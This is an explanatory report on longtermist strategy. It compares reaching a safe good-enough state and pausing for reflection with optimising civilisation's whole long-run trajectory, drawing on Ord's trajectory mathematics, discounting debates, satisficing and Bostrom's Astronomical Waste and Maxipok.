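# Reaching a Good-Enough State and Then Slowing Down, or Optimising the Whole Long-Run Future

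## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Human civilisation may last for millions or billions of years, but it also faces dangers that could end it within a few generations. Philosophers and economists have asked what people living now should do given both possibilities. Much of this work is known as longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, describes longtermism, roughly, as the view that making the far future go better is one of the main moral tasks of the present. People who accept this view, or something near it, still disagree about what to do first.

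Suppose a civilisation can choose between two plans. Under the first, it spends a century reaching a safe and decent condition, then pauses for ten thousand years before doing anything irreversible. Under the second, it spends the same century on safety and also on trying to settle, for the next billion years, which values will guide it, who will hold power, and how resources beyond the Earth will be used. The second plan splits effort between two jobs during a dangerous century, and people make the largest decisions when they know least. The first plan leaves those decisions to whoever is in charge ten thousand years later, and it depends on the pause holding.

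This choice combines three decisions: how fast to leave the present danger, how good the first stable condition must be, and how fast to go afterwards. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, someone may want to get out of danger quickly but see no need to hurry after that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), writing about when to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), recommends different speeds at different stages. For many settings of his models, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

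In this report, a good-enough state is one in which the risk of irreversible disaster is very low, lives are tolerable, and civilisation can still reach better futures. A society could meet the first two requirements and fail the third, for instance by making itself so stable that nobody can ever improve it.

### The shape of the future and what can spoil it

A trajectory is how the value of civilisation changes over its whole future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord pictures it as a curve, with time along the bottom and value at each moment as the height, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A classical utilitarian would measure the height as happiness minus suffering at that moment, but other theories of value could also count knowledge, art or the badness of inequality. Ord uses the curve to derive formulas for the value of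 changes to the trajectory, such as speed-ups and delays.

The picture requires that value can be added up, at least roughly, and that each portion of it has a date. The second requirement excludes some views. Someone who cares about the average wellbeing of all the people who will ever live can't draw this curve, because no single moment contains that average. For the same reason, neither can someone who thinks it matters that civilisation rose instead of declining, over and above what each moment contained.

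An existential catastrophe ends the curve early or lowers it permanently. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines existential risk as the risk of premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent totalitarian world regime would count, even with billions of people alive under it, but a terrible war followed by full recovery would not. Bostrom used this idea to form a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats every such outcome as "OK", so it doesn't account for how much better one surviving civilisation might be than another.

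Existential security is Ord's name for a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Keeping it low is the harder part. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand each year, civilisation has about a 99% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a pause of ten thousand years. A 99% chance of surviving that pause requires a yearly risk of around one in a million, and even at that rate, held constant, civilisation would almost certainly be destroyed within a billion years. *What is existential security* (Aird, 2020) therefore allows two forms of security. Yearly risk may be extremely low and roughly stable, which is enough for a limited time, or it may keep falling indefinitely. If risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after, the total over all time would stay below 2%.

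Lock-in is, roughly, an event after which some values, institutions or distribution of power become effectively permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman based on uncertainty. Before the event, it is notably uncertain how some feature of society will turn out in the long run; afterwards, far fewer possibilities have any real chance. On this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. If one of two rival powers comes to dominate the world, its government may go on changing for centuries, yet the outcome of the rivalry may still have shaped everything later. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, since there is no sharp line between removing a little uncertainty and removing a lot. Nor does it have to be bad. For example, a civilisation that pauses for ten thousand years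 presumably wants to lock in its own safety and as little else as possible.

### How long the future might be

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and Ord puts the typical lifespan of a species at roughly a million years. A few species, such as the horseshoe crab, have lasted for hundreds of millions. The Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years. If our descendants settled around younger or longer-lived stars, they could survive at least a thousand times longer than that.

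How much we seem to lose by pausing depends heavily on which of these figures one has in mind. Ten thousand years is twice the age of writing, but only 1% of a million years, 0.001% of a billion, and 0.000001% of a trillion. These percentages measure only the time that passes. Resources may also slip out of reach during a pause, so the full loss may be larger.

Writers sometimes call a future like this practically unbounded, meaning very long but finite. The distinction matters because if two futures each contain an infinite amount of good, adding up the good in each cannot show that one is better. Some economists have concluded that we must therefore give less weight to later value, even if there is no other reason to, just to keep the sums finite. Ord instead considers only futures of finite length and asks how the comparison between two courses of action changes as that length grows.

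### Whether later welfare counts for less

Economists routinely discount future costs and benefits, and several of their reasons are good. A sum of money is worth less to people who will be richer, and money in hand now can earn a return. These are reasons to discount goods, whereas pure time preference gives welfare itself less weight merely because it comes later. Under pure time preference, the same pain in an equally well-off person counts for less if it happens later.

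Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference. *Introduction to longtermism* gives the simplest argument, which is that suffering isn't less bad for happening a long plane ride away, and distance in time seems no different. Rejecting it doesn't require utilitarianism. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta* (delta is economists' symbol for the rate of pure time preference), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, who found no grounds for discounting future wellbeing this way. Ord adds that people may be impatient about their own treats, but that experiments find them roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations.

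A minority defence of caring more about people nearer in time appeals to "agent-relative" reasons, the kind that let a parent favour their own child. Mogensen examines whether such reasons could justify this preference. One philosopher surveyed by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* similarly held that we may give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us". This may well justify some partiality towards grandchildren. It is much harder to see how it would justify ranking strangers ten thousand years away below strangers nine thousand years away, as a constant yearly discount rate does.

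In the same survey, the median rate of pure time preference was 0.075% a year among the philosophers, only 14 of whom gave a figure, and 0.5% among 180 economists. This disagreement made little difference to climate policy, partly because the philosophers' median answers also gave more weight to inequality, which had the opposite effect, but over ten thousand years it makes an enormous difference. At 0.5% a year, welfare at the end of the pause would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of the same welfare today. At 0.075%, it would count for about one part in 1,800. So even the philosophers' median is far from neutral between present and future welfare on this timescale, and anyone who accepts the economists' median can ignore the far future.

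People can reasonably give less weight to a future benefit because civilisation may end before it arrives. Ord treats this risk as a probability rather than including it in the discount rate, because present choices can change the level of risk.

### Whose lives count

Two people who both reject discounting can still disagree about the pause if they disagree about which lives make an outcome better. On the total view, we add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so an additional happy life is an improvement. On a person-affecting view, we consider how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating additional happy people is no gain in itself.

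Suppose a slower route to safety takes fifty years longer and cuts the risk of extinction on the way from 10% to 9%. On the total view, that one percentage point is worth 1% of everything that might follow, so the delay is trivial if the future lasts even a million years. On a person-affecting view, most of what might follow doesn't count. The delay still does, and it would make most adults now alive miss the better condition they would otherwise have lived to see. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. *Full speed ahead*, a commentary on the paper, calls this focus on people alive today uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism by stressing the vast numbers who might live later.

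### Good enough and best

Optimising means looking for the best option, while satisficing, a term from the social scientist Herbert Simon, means accepting one that is good enough. Byron explains in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon wanted the simpler rule because choosing the best option requires putting a value and a probability on every possible outcome of every possible action, which no human being can do. Simon's satisficer sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and picks an action whose outcomes are all satisfactory. Taken strictly, this rule would give civilisation no guidance at present, because every available course carries some chance of disaster. That is one reason to define a good-enough state by very low risk rather than zero risk.

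Satisficing is more useful here as a rule for when to stop searching. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, compares two people in a cafeteria queue. The satisficer takes the first meal that is nourishing and tasty enough. The optimiser keeps looking until the end of the line, or until looking further isn't worth the trouble. Both may leave with the same meal, but they need different information to choose it. A careful optimiser has to estimate the chance of finding something better, how good it would be, and how much time and effort the search would take, while the satisficer only has to recognise a meal that is good enough. This gives satisficing a large practical advantage for a civilisation with very little idea what the best possible future looks like.

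*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes two meanings of "enough". An absolute standard sets a level above which nobody has to improve anything. A comparative standard requires a reasonable share of the best available improvement, however comfortable people already are. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a comparative standard when he defines a near-best future, or eutopia, as one with at least 90% of the value of the best that humanity could feasibly reach. A peaceful and prosperous world might meet any sensible absolute standard and still be only a tiny fraction of the way to a near-best future. An absolute standard seems right for the first stable condition, provided near-best futures stay reachable from there.

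Schmidtz also shows where satisficing stops being reasonable. If a seller has offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for the same house and prefers the larger, the fact that $200,000 is satisfactory is no reason to take it, because the other offer is satisfactory too. Finding something good enough can justify ending a search, but not turning down a clearly better option that is already available. On his account, settling is rational because it serves a wider goal. People accept an adequate house because they want time for the rest of their lives, and because they need to stay for a while to make the move worthwhile.

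Stopping at a good-enough state can be part of an optimal plan in this way. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and a mediocre one 20, and a civilisation that settles everything in its first century has a 30% chance of the best future and otherwise gets the mediocre one. Its expected value is 44. If pausing for ten thousand years of thought would raise that chance to 80% but carry a 1% risk of losing everything, pausing would be worth about 83, so an optimiser would pause. These numbers are invented, and it is easy to reverse the result. If pausing carried a 1% risk in every century, and settling early would have removed that risk, the value of pausing would fall to about 31 and the optimiser would settle at once. Optimisers can therefore disagree about whether to pause, and much of their disagreement is about how safe the pause would be and how much anyone would learn during it.

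### Four positions

Ord's strategy is to secure civilisation first and then take time, in what he calls a long reflection, to work out what is worth doing. William MacAskill, who has promoted that idea alongside him, now argues for working on the whole trajectory from the start, because a civilisation can survive and still fall far short of what was possible. He thinks that committing now to a particular vision would be a great mistake, so he isn't proposing to settle the next billion years today, as the starker plan above would. His goal is what Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls "a waystation rather than a final destination". Those who would keep moving argue that delay harms the people who die before the better condition arrives, and that staying in a dangerous period can be riskier than getting through it. On a fourth view, exploration, side projects and slowly formed values are worth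 something whatever they lead to, so a plan that skipped them would lose part of what made the future good, even if it reached the best destination.

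## How to compare speed, delay and direction

People who want to keep moving and people who want to stop and think can agree that a century of delay loses some value. They disagree about how much it loses and what civilisation could gain in return. In his chapter on trajectories, Ord measures both the loss and the gain on a single scale. Most of the mathematics is finding the areas of rectangles. One unexpected result is that whether it is good to reach the future sooner depends on what eventually ends it.

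### Value as an area

Let v(t) be the value of civilisation at time t, in units of value per year. The present is t = 0, and the future lasts τ years. Then v0 is the yearly value now, vτ is the yearly value at the end, and v̄ is the average yearly value over the whole future. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve of v(t), which equals the average yearly value times the number of years, so V = v̄τ.

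Ord assumes that value can be assigned to particular times and added up, and he gives later value the same weight as earlier value. He must therefore accept that, other things being equal, a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good.

Ord thinks either the length of the future or the quality of each moment in it could make it a billion times more valuable than our own century. Nobody knows what the curve of value over time will look like, so he looks for changes whose value depends on only a few of the curve's features, such as its length and its height at each end.

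### Arriving a year earlier or later

An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier by a small amount of time, δt. In a one-year advancement, science, wealth, institutions and moral attitudes all get a year ahead of where they would have been, and stay a year ahead. Ord suspects this would take something like a year's work by everyone alive, so even very good projects are more likely to advance the future by days than by years.

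To find the value of an advancement, divide the area under the curve into three pieces:

- A is the value of the next δt years as they would have gone without the advancement.
- B is the value of everything after that, up to the end at τ.
- C is the value of the δt years just after τ, if civilisation had survived to live through them.

Without the advancement, civilisation goes through A and then B, so V = A + B. With it, civilisation skips A and finishes B with δt years left.

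The end time is exogenous if an outside event, such as the death of the sun, fixes it. Civilisation then uses the years it saved to live through C, so the future is worth B + C instead of A + B, a change of C − A. If δt is short, the curve is nearly flat across each slice, so A is about v0δt and C is about vτδt. The advancement therefore replaces some time at today's level with the same amount of time at the final level, and is worth about (vτ − v0)δt.

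The end time is endogenous if civilisation's own development brings about the end. Suppose some technology always destroys its inventors soon after they discover it. When progress comes a year sooner, so does the discovery, and nobody lives through C. The future is then worth only B, a change of −A, or about −v0δt, because civilisation loses some time at today's level and gains nothing in exchange. The advancement is therefore bad unless v0 is negative, as it might be if we count the suffering of farmed animals.

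Neither formula contains τ. An advancement brings every later milestone forward, but between the start and the end the same things happen, only on different dates. It is therefore worth no more in a billion-year future than in a million-year one, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value.

A delay is the reverse of an advancement and adds an extra period at today's level to the start. If the end is exogenous, each year of delay reduces total value by vτ − v0. If the end is endogenous, each year of delay gives civilisation an extra year at today's level and loses nothing.

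### Changing the pace, the level or the chance of survival

Ord separates advancements from speed-ups, which people often confuse. A speed-up permanently changes the pace of progress. With a 1% speed-up, civilisation does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. If the pace rises by a factor of γ, a history that would have lasted τ years takes τ/γ years. With an exogenous end, civilisation spends the remaining years at about the final level, so it gains if that level is above the average. With an endogenous end, it spends less time at every level, good or bad.

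Other changes raise the curve. A gain adds a fixed amount, δv, to the value of every later moment, while an enhancement multiplies that value by some factor. Saving a species might be a gain, if its value each year is the same however large civilisation becomes. Better values might be an enhancement, if they make everything a civilisation does a little better.

For existential risk, Ord uses a simple model in which civilisation faces one gamble at the start and, if it loses, the future is worth nothing. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125, which is mathematically the same as a 1.25% enhancement.

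In an invented example, today's level is 1, it rises in a straight line over ten thousand years to a plateau of 100, and the future lasts a million years. The climb takes up only 1% of that time, so the average level is almost 100 and the future is worth about 100 million.

| Change | Effect on total value | Grows with | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, exogenous end | (vτ − v0)δt | Height | One year: +99 |
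| Advancement, endogenous end | −v0δt | Neither | One year: −1 |
| Speed-up, exogenous end | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | Both | 1%: about +4,900 |
| Speed-up, endogenous end | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ | Both | 1%: about −1 million |
| Gain | δvτ | Length | 0.1 a year: +100,000 |
| Enhancement | (γ − 1)v̄τ | Both | 0.1%: +100,000 |
| Better chance of survival | (γ − 1)v̄τ | Both | 80% to 81%: +1.25 million |

The exogenous speed-up does badly here because civilisation spends most of the future on a plateau. The speed-up gets it there about a century sooner, and after that there is no further progress to speed up.

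If the future is worth 100 million, one more percentage point of survival chance is worth 1 million. Ord's last figure is larger because the figures for the other changes assume that civilisation survives. With an 80% chance of survival, each of those changes is worth four-fifths of the figure shown. The ratios between the changes are the same whether we use Ord's figures or the adjusted ones.

A one-year advancement is thus worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as one percentage point of survival, even if it doesn't change the date when civilisation ends. For a future spent mostly on a high plateau, Ord's rule of thumb is that an advancement is worth more than a rise in the chance of survival only if the advancement, as a fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, is larger than the proportional rise. In a million-year future, getting a year ahead is about as good as making survival one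 part in a million more likely, which seems much easier.

Delay seems to lose little value for the same reason. With an exogenous end, waiting a century at today's level loses 99 × 100, or 9,900, in value. That is about one ten-thousandth of the value of the future, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival from 80% to just over 80.008%. If the future lasts a billion years instead, the rise needed is a thousand times smaller.

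By the same arithmetic, the ten-thousand-year pause would reduce total value by 990,000, or about 1%, if it happened at today's level. If civilisation first climbed to a level of 50 and paused there, the loss would be about half as large. To make up for that loss, the pause has to improve the chance of survival, or the quality of everything afterwards, by between 0.5% and 1%. That seems modest, but it assumes that the pause adds no danger of its own and that no resources become unreachable in the meantime.

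### When these results change

Advancements are much more valuable if value grows exponentially until the end. Arriving a year earlier then makes every later moment better by the same percentage, as an enhancement would. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for very long. If civilisation spread through space, value would probably grow more like the volume of an expanding sphere because of physical limits, rising with the cube of time.

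An advancement can also be temporary. The best kind would last until civilisation reached its peak and then fade, bringing the peak forward without hastening the decline. Ord points out that Bostrom was considering this kind in 2003, when he compared the value lost by delaying technology with the value of reducing existential risk. For such an advancement, it does not matter whether the end is exogenous or endogenous, because the advancement has faded by then.

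A claim to have permanently raised the curve is harder to justify, because the improvement must be one that would never have happened otherwise. If somebody else would have made the same discovery thirty years later, the discoverer has only brought it forward. Ord applies this even to farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever started it first probably didn't permanently change the pace of history. Saving something irreplaceable can meet this requirement, and so can improving a society's values shortly before lock-in. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets it more easily, since the loss is irreversible by definition.

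### The argument for advancing progress

Economists have a familiar argument that even a brief burst of faster progress is valuable. Matt Clancy (2026), in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, considers a single year in which American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2%, after which growth returns to 2%. Everyone is then about 0.1% richer in every later year than they would have been. This is a small advancement, which puts the country permanently about 18 days ahead.

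Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that this argument leaves out humanity's end. If that end is endogenous, so that advancing progress also brings it closer, he compares the advancement to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. Historical evidence that progress has made lives longer, freer and richer can't settle whether it also brings humanity's end closer.

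Economists can miss this if they model progress as continuing for ever. When someone pulls an endless curve to the left, there is always more curve to fill the gap. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme. People this year receive the benefits that would have gone to people next year, who receive those of the year after, and nobody ever has to go without. In a finite future somebody does, unless the end stays where it was and civilisation gets an additional year at the top. (Whether a planner may assume an endless future is a separate problem.)

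Ord lists plausible endings of both kinds. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun are exogenous, while nuclear war, exhausted resources and slow decay under accumulated bureaucracy are endogenous. He doesn't say which kind is more likely. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad, and his argument doesn't undermine the case that progress is better than stasis. He objects that advocates of faster progress need to answer a question they rarely discuss.

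### Replies on behalf of progress

One reply is to discount the future. With enough pure time preference, a lost year in the distant future hardly counts, and getting good things sooner is worth a lot. Ord accepts that this works, but thinks it is an unattractive way to defend progress because it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". It also won't persuade anyone who rejects pure time preference.

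A better reply weighs the two possibilities by how much value is at stake in each. Let p be the chance that the end is exogenous. The expected value of a one-year advancement is then p(vτ − v0) − (1 − p)v0, or pvτ − v0, which is positive when p exceeds v0/vτ. If the final years are ten times as good as today's, a chance above 10% is enough, as Ord notes. He calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. In the example above, the final years are a hundred times as good, so a chance above 1% is enough.

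*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* takes this further, arguing that a civilisation that destroys itself probably spread less far, governed itself less wisely and ended earlier than one with an exogenous end. Futures with exogenous ends should therefore contain most of the value, and the essay concludes that we should act mainly as if we were in one of them. On Ord's formulas, an advancement is worth more if civilisation reaches a greater height but not if it lasts longer, so the argument depends mainly on the point about spreading far. The essay concedes that slowing down is better if, for example, endogenous ends are fifteen times as likely as exogenous ones and futures with exogenous ends are only ten times as valuable.

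This calculation also assumes that an advancement doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. In the example, even if the end is certain to be exogenous, a one-year advancement loses its whole benefit if the faster pace makes survival one part in a million less likely. So an advancement's effects on risk, in either direction, can easily outweigh its other effects.

Some defenders of progress therefore argue that moving faster lets civilisation skip danger. Suppose the chance of extinction this year is one in a thousand, and civilisation avoids it by jumping a year ahead. In the example, avoiding that risk is worth about 100,000, while the year lost is worth 1. Whether the danger can be skipped depends on where it comes from. Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as civilisation stays in some condition, from transition risk, which comes from changing conditions. Living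 among poorly guarded nuclear weapons is mostly a state risk, so spending less time that way reduces the danger. Switching on an untested and very powerful machine is a transition risk, and doing it a year sooner doesn't make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out when faster growth lowers total risk for each kind.

Progress might also protect people from natural disasters. Ord is doubtful, because the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below one in a thousand per century, while progress seems to be creating larger risks. Even so, natural risk at that upper limit is about one in 100,000 per year, so in the example, getting a perfect defence one year sooner would be worth up to 1,000, ten times the direct benefit of a one-year advancement. But if the same progress added more than one in 100,000 to the chance of a man-made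 catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

Others say that a growing economy keeps society stable, much as a moving bicycle stays upright. Ord finds this plausible, but it supports a particular rate of growth rather than faster growth in general. If societies are most stable when their economies grow at 3–5% a year, they have a reason to speed up from 2%, and possibly to slow down from 5%.

### Which kinds of progress

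All of this treats progress as one thing that moves at one speed. About ten years before Ord's essay, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that the mix of different kinds of progress matters much more than the pace. Material progress can't continue indefinitely. If the economy grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would become about 10^86 times its present size, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. People in the distant future will therefore live after most progress has ended, and it will make little difference to them whether it ended a century sooner. In Christiano's example, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much better to live through, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years earlier.

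Christiano also thought that people create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change the future. Faster overall progress brings the dangers and the means of coping with them at nearly the same rate. How fast people learn to solve such problems, compared with how fast they create them, could make a lasting difference. He judged this about ten times as important as the overall pace, though he believed faster progress is very good for people living in the next few generations.

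Acting on this idea is usually called differential progress, which EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. Bostrom first proposed the idea for technology, as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Ord is open to it, but points out that it defends only certain kinds of progress. Also, if advancing everything together would be bad, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. The remaining parts may well be technology, science and economic growth, which most advocates of progress want to accelerate.

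People would also have to know which parts of technological progress are dangerous and which are safe. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who could have guessed that their work might lead to large explosives but didn't foresee bombs that could destroy whole cities. Advances in one field also help others in ways that are hard to predict. Many people in progress studies, a movement that investigates the causes of scientific and economic progress, go further and say that nobody has any idea what the long-term future holds or any ability to influence it, according to Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue*.

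Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, makes a similar objection to those who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future, arguing that they have to show that delay puts civilisation on a permanently better course rather than postponing the same outcome. This is Ord's test for a lasting improvement, and it applies just as much to a long pause. If people spend ten thousand years thinking and then do what they would have done anyway, they have only delayed it. But ignorance about the far future is an equally good reason to doubt claims that an advancement will benefit it. Barnett avoids that problem by basing his case on people alive today.

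### What the areas leave out

Ord compares one definite trajectory with another, while real choices are between large sets of possible trajectories with different probabilities. He proposes extending the framework to cover these, perhaps by giving each trajectory its own changing level of risk. One difficulty is that the expected length of the future can be infinite even though every possible future is finite. This happens if the chance of surviving beyond year t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Ord's approximations also work best for changes that are small compared with the whole trajectory. A ten-thousand-year pause is 1% of a million-year future but half of a twenty-thousand-year one.

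The curve doesn't cover all the value in the universe, and Ord explains in a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that he doesn't intend it to. If other animals outlive us, or other civilisations exist elsewhere, their lives continue after our curve stops.

The order of events doesn't affect the area. A civilisation that rises steadily from 1 to 99 gets the same score as one that falls from 99 to 1 over the same period, although many people would much prefer the first. Someone who cares about the shape of the whole could agree that every formula in the table calculates area correctly and still deny that area is what matters. They might also reject the album analogy, since cutting a good song can improve an album or ruin it.

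Ord also says that his framework covers only value, and leaves out personal freedoms and rules that people must never break. Suppose two civilisations each wait a century, one because its citizens keep voting to and the other because a world police force arrests anyone who builds something new. If life is equally good in both, the loss is 9,900 either way. Barnett argues that caution on the scale of a whole society usually requires coercion, and starts from a presumption in favour of liberty. Anyone who shares that presumption could agree that a century's delay loses little compared with what it gains and still think nobody has the right to impose it.

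## Secure the future first, then take time to choose

The case for putting safety ahead of speed, even when speed is worth an enormous amount, comes largely from Bostrom's short 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Its first half reads like an argument for hurrying. Energy from stars elsewhere in the universe goes to waste until people or their descendants settle there, and Bostrom estimates how many lives the wasted energy could have supported.

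Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^23 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses over ten trillion (10^13) lives. His second estimate supposes that future people are computer simulations. He assumes that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. One star could then run 10^25 minds and the whole supercluster 10^38, or about 10^29 lives for each second of delay.

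Bostrom argues that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", even though these figures seem to make faster technological progress more urgent than almost anything else. Settling the stars late loses far less than never settling them, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

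The figure of ten million years comes from the same comparison of fractions as Ord's rule of thumb for advancements. If the resources would last a billion years and go to waste at a steady rate, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of them, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth at least that much. If the chance starts at 80%, raising it to 81% is worth a delay of about 12 million years.

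### Which premises matter

The number of lives doesn't affect this last calculation, so it isn't the reason to put safety before speed. If the supercluster could hold a million times as many people, delay and extinction would each lose a million times as many lives, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of ten million years. The huge numbers do matter when a utilitarian compares reducing existential risk with ordinary good causes such as curing diseases, because they are the reason to care so much about the far future.

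Safety comes first because any likely delay is a tiny fraction of the time available. Bostrom overstates this a little when he writes that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. In a billion-year future, settling the stars a year sooner would be worth an added risk of less than about one in a billion, though probably no one could measure a risk that small.

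The conclusion also depends heavily on giving later welfare the same weight as earlier welfare. In the survey by Nesje and colleagues, the median rate of pure time preference was 0.075% a year among philosophers and 0.5% among economists. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% would justify a delay of only about 13 years at the philosophers' rate and two years at the economists'. Bostrom says that his point about waste would still hold with some discounting. That may be true, but the discounting would remove most of the case for patience.

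His argument depends on value adding up across people, at least in part, but it can still hold if this premise is weakened somewhat. If a few billion good lives at a time achieve nearly everything worth achieving, a larger population adds little. Delaying settlement would then lose even less value, while extinction would still lose almost the whole future.

The premise people most often reject is that creating additional happy lives is good. Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, which does without this premise. On that view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people. That would be a terrible disaster, but he thought it roughly comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come first. He added that some people then alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space,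 especially if medicine could stop ageing. Someone with a person-affecting view who takes that chance seriously has a strong reason to want fast progress, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. His 2026 paper develops this argument.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom treats delay as worthwhile if it lowers risk, but he does not recommend a pause for thought. A delay that reduced no risk would be a loss.

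### Maxipok and the rocket in mid-air

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, states this conclusion as his Maxipok rule, which is to make avoiding existential catastrophe as likely as possible. He means it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral aims. He thinks the rule is useful because altruism is scarce and people shouldn't spread it over many projects that achieve little. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing whatever has the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so the worst case is always extinction soon, and following maximin would mean enjoying the present as if there were no future.

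How much Maxipok demands depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest levels possible, and he describes four kinds of catastrophe in terms of maturity. Humanity could go extinct before reaching it, or survive without ever reaching it, which he calls permanent stagnation. Humanity could also reach maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of its potential, or reach it with good prospects and ruin them later.

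This rules out one version of getting safe and stopping. Bostrom's examples of permanent stagnation include a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. He would count life under such a regime as an existential catastrophe if it never ended, even if its citizens were comfortable and faced hardly any danger. Whether a pause is stagnation in this sense depends on whether people can end it.

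Bostrom thinks humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory, one with a high chance of avoiding catastrophe, rather than a state in which it could remain for some time. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket on its launch pad is in a fairly sustainable state, since it could stand there for a long time before wind and weather destroyed it, and so is a rocket drifting in space. A rocket in mid-air is not, because it is burning fuel that will soon run out. The crew could throttle back until it hovered, which would keep it in place for longer, but it would crash when the fuel was gone. They would do better to burn fuel faster and get into space.

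In a 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put this century's existential risk at about one in six and said that a period this dangerous could last only "a handful of centuries". If the risk stayed at one in six per century, civilisation would have a 40% chance of surviving five centuries, a 16% chance of surviving ten, and about a one in 80 million chance of surviving a ten-thousand-year pause. Civilisation would therefore need to become much safer before pausing for that long, and getting there may involve more technology and, for a while, more danger.

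Unlike a rocket in mid-flight, which can't return to the launch pad, a civilisation could in principle give up its most dangerous technologies. If natural extinction risk is below one in a thousand per century, as Ord believes, people living more simply might last 100,000 years or more on average. But they would have to stop anyone from rediscovering those technologies, and if they never developed further, Bostrom would call it permanent stagnation.

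Bostrom doesn't conclude that faster is always better either. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that is easy to make, causes enormous destruction and has no effective defence. If the urn contains one, a civilisation that keeps drawing before it can coordinate globally may eventually draw it. Technology, insight and coordination may therefore have to grow in a particular order, and the shortest route to having all three may not be the safest. Bostrom admits that the problem of finding the best route has no known solution, unlike the problem of how fast a rocket should burn its fuel.

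### Ord's three stages

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a plan that puts safety first. Humanity would reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and finally achieve its potential.

Aird quotes Ord, who divides the first stage into two jobs that people can do at the same time. The first is to preserve humanity's potential by dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. The second is to protect that potential over the longer run by building institutions and habits for handling new dangers as they appear.

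Ord thinks of the total risk over all of history as a budget that each generation draws on and nobody can refill. Humanity can stay within it even if the risk per century falls slowly. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%. This needn't require ever greater effort, because some work lowers risk in many later centuries. For example, an institution that investigates new dangers can go on doing so long after its founders have died. Humanity may also run out of dangerous things to invent.

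Existential security in this sense fits Bostrom's preference for trajectories. People could go thousands of years without settling the stars while the risk they faced kept falling. They would need to preserve the process that reduces risk, and that process might require new science, better institutions and a good deal of social change.

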